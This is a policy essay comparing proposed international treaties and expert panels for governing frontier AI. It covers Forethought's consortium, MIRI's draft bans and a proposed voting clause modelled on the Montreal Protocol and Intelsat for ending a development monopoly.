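Two international groups already assess AI for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026. Its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them, but does not recommend policies.

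The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and must report every year. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

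The panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Its main warning, according to the United Nations (2026), was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. If that is still true when governments consider ending a monopoly, they will have a reason not to end it. The panel also said, according to beSpacific's *UN*, that governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. Evidence that a consortium had escaped its members' control could also come too late.

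Neither group could certify anything at present, because governments have not asked either to decide whether a restriction should end, and neither has a right to inspect laboratories or see confidential records. Annual reports would also be too slow for approving particular systems. METR's reviews in October and November covered models that Anthropic had in July, and even a few months' delay matters when developers keep replacing their models. A certification panel would need permanent staff. Its findings should name the models and methods they cover and expire after a fixed period.

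The two groups' opinions would also not be fully independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Governments should not treat agreement between the groups as independent confirmation, although his influence on both does not make either wrong.

Political acceptance may be the harder problem for the UN panel. The General Assembly approved its membership by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. A government that rejected the panel as a source of advice would be unlikely to let it decide whether an AI monopoly should end.

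The existing groups could still help a certification panel get started. The International AI Safety Report could identify which tests researchers consider reliable, and the UN panel could review a draft list of conditions or suggest experts from countries with few AI laboratories. This work fits their present roles. Inspections and a formal finding would require governments to create a new body by treaty or give one of the existing groups powers it has never had.

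## Who would vote on ending AI exclusivity, and who would be bound

A two-key design also needs a political vote, so a treaty would have to set how many votes certification requires and what the losing side must accept. Three draft treaties on advanced AI have decision rules detailed enough to compare with the Montreal Protocol's. Only Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would create an exclusive consortium. The other two, both from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They are *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

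| Draft | What the experts do | Votes needed to revise the limits | How the restrictions could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A committee decides, if necessary, when AGI has arrived | Apparently a simple majority, which the US holds alone | An amendment by two-thirds, or a replacement treaty by 2045 at the latest |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A secretariat proposes changes to the limits | 8 of 15 council members, if all vote | An amendment that no Party rejects |
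| Scher and colleagues | A technical body proposes changes to the limits | The US and China can each veto | An amendment that the US and China both accept |

### A consortium with a deadline and no default

Forethought's consortium would have nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could not train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the consortium approved and could check that the model would not help to automate AI research. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue.

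Votes would be based on investment. The US would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that respect the ban would share 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as amending the treaty or publishing a model, would need two-thirds of the vote.

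The two-thirds rule may constrain the US less than it seems to. Forethought does not specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass a major decision alone. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree, but the draft treaty text in the appendix omits that requirement. With or without the requirement, the US could block any decision, because all the others together hold only 48 per cent.

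The draft treaty is interim. Its members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, so if they built AGI in 2032 they would have until 2037. The expert committee's finding would therefore start the five-year period. But the committee would judge what AI can do, not whether outsiders could build it safely. Forethought leaves open how members would adopt the new arrangements, whether these would have to end exclusivity, and what would happen if the deadline passed without agreement.

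Raising the 10^27 limit may be a quicker way to end exclusivity. The consortium can change the limit, and Forethought does not list this among the major decisions. The US alone could then apparently open frontier AI to everyone, without any expert finding, by raising the limit beyond what any company could afford to reach. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission may be an oversight.

### How Intelsat's interim terms ended

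Forethought took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The founding text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), included a timetable for its own replacement. By 1 January 1969 the governing committee had to recommend permanent terms in a report "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The US then had three months to call a conference, and members aimed to have the new terms in force by the start of 1970. The interim terms would continue until the new ones took effect.

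Delay in replacing Intelsat's interim terms favoured the US. Under those terms, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Governments agreed on the permanent terms only in May 1971, and these took effect in February 1973, three years late. The permanent terms capped the American share at 40 per cent, ended an American company's role as manager, and created a procedure for approving separate satellite systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

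Intelsat is a better precedent than whaling for a dominant government giving up a privileged position on roughly the terms it had promised. The US had accepted the later renegotiation in exchange for a quick and favourable first agreement. It also had less to lose than the host of an AI monopoly would, since armed forces built their own satellite systems. No one assessed the arrangement independently, because the committee that wrote the report was made up of the members themselves. With AI, a three-year overrun could give the leading government time to make its position permanent.

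### MIRI's fifteen-seat council and its council of two

The treaty on the book's website would ban everyone from training models with more than 10^24 operations, so there would be no monopoly to end, but its Parties would still need a way to relax the ban. A technical secretariat would propose changes to the limits, and a council of 15 governments would have 24 hours to seek consensus before deciding by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. In an emergency the head of the secretariat could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

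Of the three, this comes closest to a two-key design for revising limits, because the secretariat must propose any lasting change and the council must agree to it. The secretariat would have more control than the ozone panels but less independence, since the council appoints its head and can recall that person by a two-thirds vote.

Loosening the ban for the whole world would be easier than making one supervised exception. If all 15 members vote, eight can raise the limit for everyone. Exempting a particular activity, such as medical research, takes ten votes under *Article IV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, and the head of the secretariat must also consider it safe.

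Ending the ban openly would be far harder, because *Article XIV* of the same draft requires every Party to accept an amendment. If the council recommends one, silence counts as acceptance, but a single rejection within 90 days defeats it. This rule is meant to keep short-term pressure from weakening the treaty. One government could therefore keep the ban in the treaty indefinitely while eight raised the limit until it no longer restricted anyone. The draft does not define how far the limit could rise before the increase counted as a change of purpose and required an amendment.

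Scher and colleagues replace the 15 governments with two, the US and China, which could later admit others. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. An emergency change again lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either government could undo an urgent tightening by withholding its agreement.

An amendment would take effect as soon as the US and China agreed on it. Other countries could only suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. This power would be broader than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause because it would cover the whole treaty, and most of the governments bound by it would have no vote.

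Scher and colleagues discuss conditions under which the restrictions might end, such as a multi-year record of solving AI alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They leave these conditions out of the treaty text, so the two governments could lift the ban against expert advice or keep it after every condition had been met.

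### A clause in seven steps

None of the three drafts links an expert finding about outside developers to a vote on letting them in. A clause that did so might work like this:

1. Every year a standing panel assesses whether specified kinds of outside developer could build frontier AI safely.
2. The panel publishes its answer (yes, no or not enough evidence) along with any dissents.
3. After a yes, any member may propose opening frontier AI to the developers that the finding covers. All members receive the proposal 60 days before they meet. They may narrow it after that but not widen it.
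4. Members have 14 days to reach consensus.
5. If they fail, they vote. Adoption takes two-thirds of the members voting yes or no, including a majority of the hosts (members with frontier computing facilities on their territory) and a majority of the rest.
6. The decision binds every member after 90 days. In the first year outsiders work only on the consortium's computers, and in the second they may use their own under licence. Exclusivity ends in the third. Each stage begins only if the panel's latest report still supports it.
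7. The panel can suspend any stage for 30 days if it finds a serious danger. A simple majority of all members can extend the suspension or reverse the stage.

The steps follow the same order as the ozone procedure, but the deadlines are shorter. Six months' notice works for refrigerants, but a finding about AI could be out of date by the time governments voted. MIRI's 24-hour limit is too short, since many delegations could not get instructions from home in time. A fixed period for seeking consensus would also prevent disputes about whether delegates had tried hard enough to agree, like the one over pentachlorophenol.

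Unlike the ozone panels, this panel has a veto in the second and third steps, because governments may be unable to undo a mistaken decision to open frontier AI to outsiders. But a panel captured by the consortium could use its veto to protect the monopoly indefinitely, so the veto should cover only decisions to open frontier AI. Members should still be able to replace the consortium's managers or halt its work without the panel's approval. If the panel misses its deadline because the consortium has withheld records, the consortium should have to stop training new models until it hands over the records.

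The last step adopts MIRI's emergency power, but only for restricting development. It also drops the requirement for a majority of hosts, because governments with laboratories of their own are the most likely to defend a dangerous one.

### Forty members and six hosts

Suppose the consortium has 40 members, six of them hosts. If all of them vote, a proposal needs 27 votes, including at least four from the hosts and at least 18 from the other 34 members.

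| Hosts voting yes (of 6) | Others voting yes (of 34) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 37 | Fails, because 3 of 6 is not a majority |
| 4 | 23 | 27 | Passes, despite 13 votes against |
| 6 | 21 | 27 | Passes, despite 13 votes against |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

Three hosts can defeat a proposal that the other 37 members support. The members without facilities would need 14 votes to do the same. Requiring a majority of their group gives them no extra protection, because even with all six hosts in favour, a proposal needs 21 of their votes to reach the required total of 27, and 21 is already a majority of their group. The group rule therefore protects only the hosts, much as the Montreal Protocol's group rule now protects only developed countries.

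If the US and China are the only hosts, a majority of hosts requires both, so either could veto a proposal that all 38 other members supported. This would resemble the council of two that Scher and colleagues propose, except that the other members could block a deal between the two powers. A reluctant host could also let a proposal through without endorsing it by abstaining. If China abstained and the US voted yes, the only host voting would be in favour.

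A single secure facility like the one in the MAGIC proposal would give its host country a veto. Forethought's plan would put half of the computing power in the US and half in one or more other founding countries, so there could be between two and nine hosts. The choice of sites would therefore decide which countries could prolong the monopoly. A treaty should fix the list of hosts before the panel reports, or governments may open or close data centres to change the result.

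Counting a tie within a group as approval would weaken the veto. The council of the International Seabed Authority works roughly this way, according to Forethought's survey of international organisations. Four of the six hosts would then have to vote no to block a proposal, and if there were only two hosts, both would have to vote no. The US or China could lose a vote under this rule, which is fairer to the other members but makes both countries less likely to sign.

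### What the losing side would have to do

Unlike most ozone adjustments, certification would mainly remove a restriction, so a government that lost the vote would have to do less to comply. It could keep its own ban and refuse to license any laboratory on its territory.

That would matter little if the government had little computing power. But if two of the six hosts lost the vote and owned most of the world's advanced chips, their bans at home would leave much of the monopoly in place. Developers elsewhere would be allowed to build frontier AI but would lack the chips to do it.

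The losing governments would also have to tolerate what others did, for example by no longer denying chips to licensed laboratories. Both MIRI drafts go beyond trade restrictions and allow a Party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. A government that had voted no because it thought outside laboratories were dangerous might claim the same right. The certification clause would need to rule out such attacks on licensed laboratories, although a frightened government might attack anyway.

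A duty to share would be harder to enforce. Outside developers might need the consortium's safety methods, or supervised access to its models, and the host that controlled the building could refuse to provide either. If it did, certification could be unsafe as well as ineffective, because outsiders would build powerful systems with worse methods. The panel should therefore base a favourable finding only on methods that outsiders already have, or that the consortium has placed beyond any one host's control.

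A reversal would be the hardest decision to impose. If members voted to shut outside laboratories again, a government that disagreed would have to close facilities that might by then be central to its economy and armed forces. A reversal is the nearest equivalent to an ozone adjustment, since it requires the outvoted government to give something up. The scheme's safety also depends on being able to impose one, because opening frontier AI in stages makes sense only if members can go back.

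Governments that want to end the monopoly can lose as well. If 26 of the 40 vote yes, they have a clear majority, but the ban still binds them. Some might accept that for a year or two. After several defeats, they might conclude that the hosts will never agree, and begin work in secret or leave.

### Why a major power might refuse to obey

Countries stood to lose trade if they left the Montreal Protocol, and poorer ones also stood to lose funding. Forethought proposes similar incentives. Countries that respected the limit would get cheap access to some of the consortium's models, a share of its profits and the right to trade in AI products. Only members could buy the most advanced chips. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

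These incentives would probably keep a country from leaving if it depended on the consortium for its AI. They are weaker for a host country, which might keep the chips and even the models if it left. Forethought expects governments that believe AGI is close to fear "total disempowerment" if another country reaches it first. No government thought it would lose its independence by giving up CFCs, and industry could usually offer a substitute. A government that believes AI will decide its security has no substitute for it, and may see lost trade as minor by comparison.

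The same fear could keep other members in. A country with no facility of its own would lose its access if it left, and would then face the consortium's AI from outside. Hosts also depend on others for supplies. Forethought suggests that countries in the semiconductor supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. Withholding these would slow a host's expansion, but its existing chips would keep working, perhaps long enough to finish the system that everyone feared.

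The drafts therefore add physical controls to the legal duties. Under Forethought's draft, the consortium's models would be encrypted and divided among the nine founders, and six would have to agree before anyone could use them. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Scher and colleagues mention other options: switches that let the US and China turn off each other's chips, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and data centres in third countries.

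Such controls could bind a host in a way that a vote cannot, but they are still largely ideas. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state. A model must also be in usable form while it runs, which may give the host a chance to copy it. The controls would be much less effective once outside laboratories had models of their own.

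Both MIRI drafts make withdrawal difficult. A government must give 12 months' notice, much as under the Montreal Protocol, but in that time it must also surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it resumes dangerous work after leaving, it remains open to attack. MIRI acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A threat of force against the US or China would be even less credible, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

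### Governments that would not be outvoted

Powerful governments have often avoided treaties that let others outvote them, or have secured a veto before joining. In Forethought's survey, security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85 per cent of the votes, and only the US has enough votes to block them alone.

The Law of the Sea Convention, which created the Seabed Authority, is a closer case. In a statement of 29 January 1982, now in the Reagan Library, President Reagan set conditions for supporting the treaty, including that no amendment should take effect without the approval of the participating states, including the consent of the US Senate. The conference adopted the convention over American objections, and Reagan refused to sign it. The amendment rule was only one of several complaints, and perhaps not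 a decisive one. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, which opposes the convention, quotes a June 1982 diary entry in which Reagan wrote that he had decided not to sign even without the seabed mining provisions.

Five years later the same administration signed the Montreal Protocol, so it evidently did not object to every rule that could bind the US against its will. But the Protocol gave heavy consumers such as the US extra voting weight, and its adjustment power, which covered only eight chemicals, was much narrower than a power to open or close frontier AI would be.

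### A binding vote and the price of joining

The main argument for the seven-step clause is that without one, the monopoly would continue until its most powerful members chose to end it or one of them broke away. In neither case would anyone have to show that outsiders could work safely. The clause would require experts to say publicly every year whether outsiders could do so. It would also give the other members more influence. They can never outvote the US in Forethought's consortium and have no vote in the council of two, but under the clause, if there were six hosts, they could end the monopoly with the support of only four of them.

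The clause might also work without any member being outvoted, as the ozone procedure apparently has. A host that wanted to keep the monopoly after a favourable finding would have to explain why. It might ask for a slower timetable or stricter inspections instead of voting no, and the other members could often accept that.

The main objection is that the governments that most need to be bound are the ones most able to refuse. If others can outvote them, they may not join, and if the US or China stayed out, there would be no monopoly. If they have a veto, they may join, but the vote can no longer force them to give up their advantage. Money and trade helped persuade governments to accept being outvoted on ozone, but would probably not persuade a government that expects AI to determine its survival.

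This objection means that the vote cannot be relied on to coerce a united group of hosts. It matters less if there are several hosts with different interests, because four of the six could then outvote the other two, which would need the remaining members' chips, markets and expertise. With only two hosts, the clause would amount to a deal between the US and China, with a public expert report and subject to other members' approval.

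A different voting rule might work better for two hosts. In the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. An AI treaty could likewise provide that a favourable finding by the panel opens the first, supervised stage unless both hosts object, so that neither could prolong the monopoly alone. This would give the panel a great deal of power, and a host with good reason to think the panel was wrong could not stop it without its rival's help. The two governments would be most likely to accept such a rule at the start, before they knew which of them would later want the monopoly to continue.
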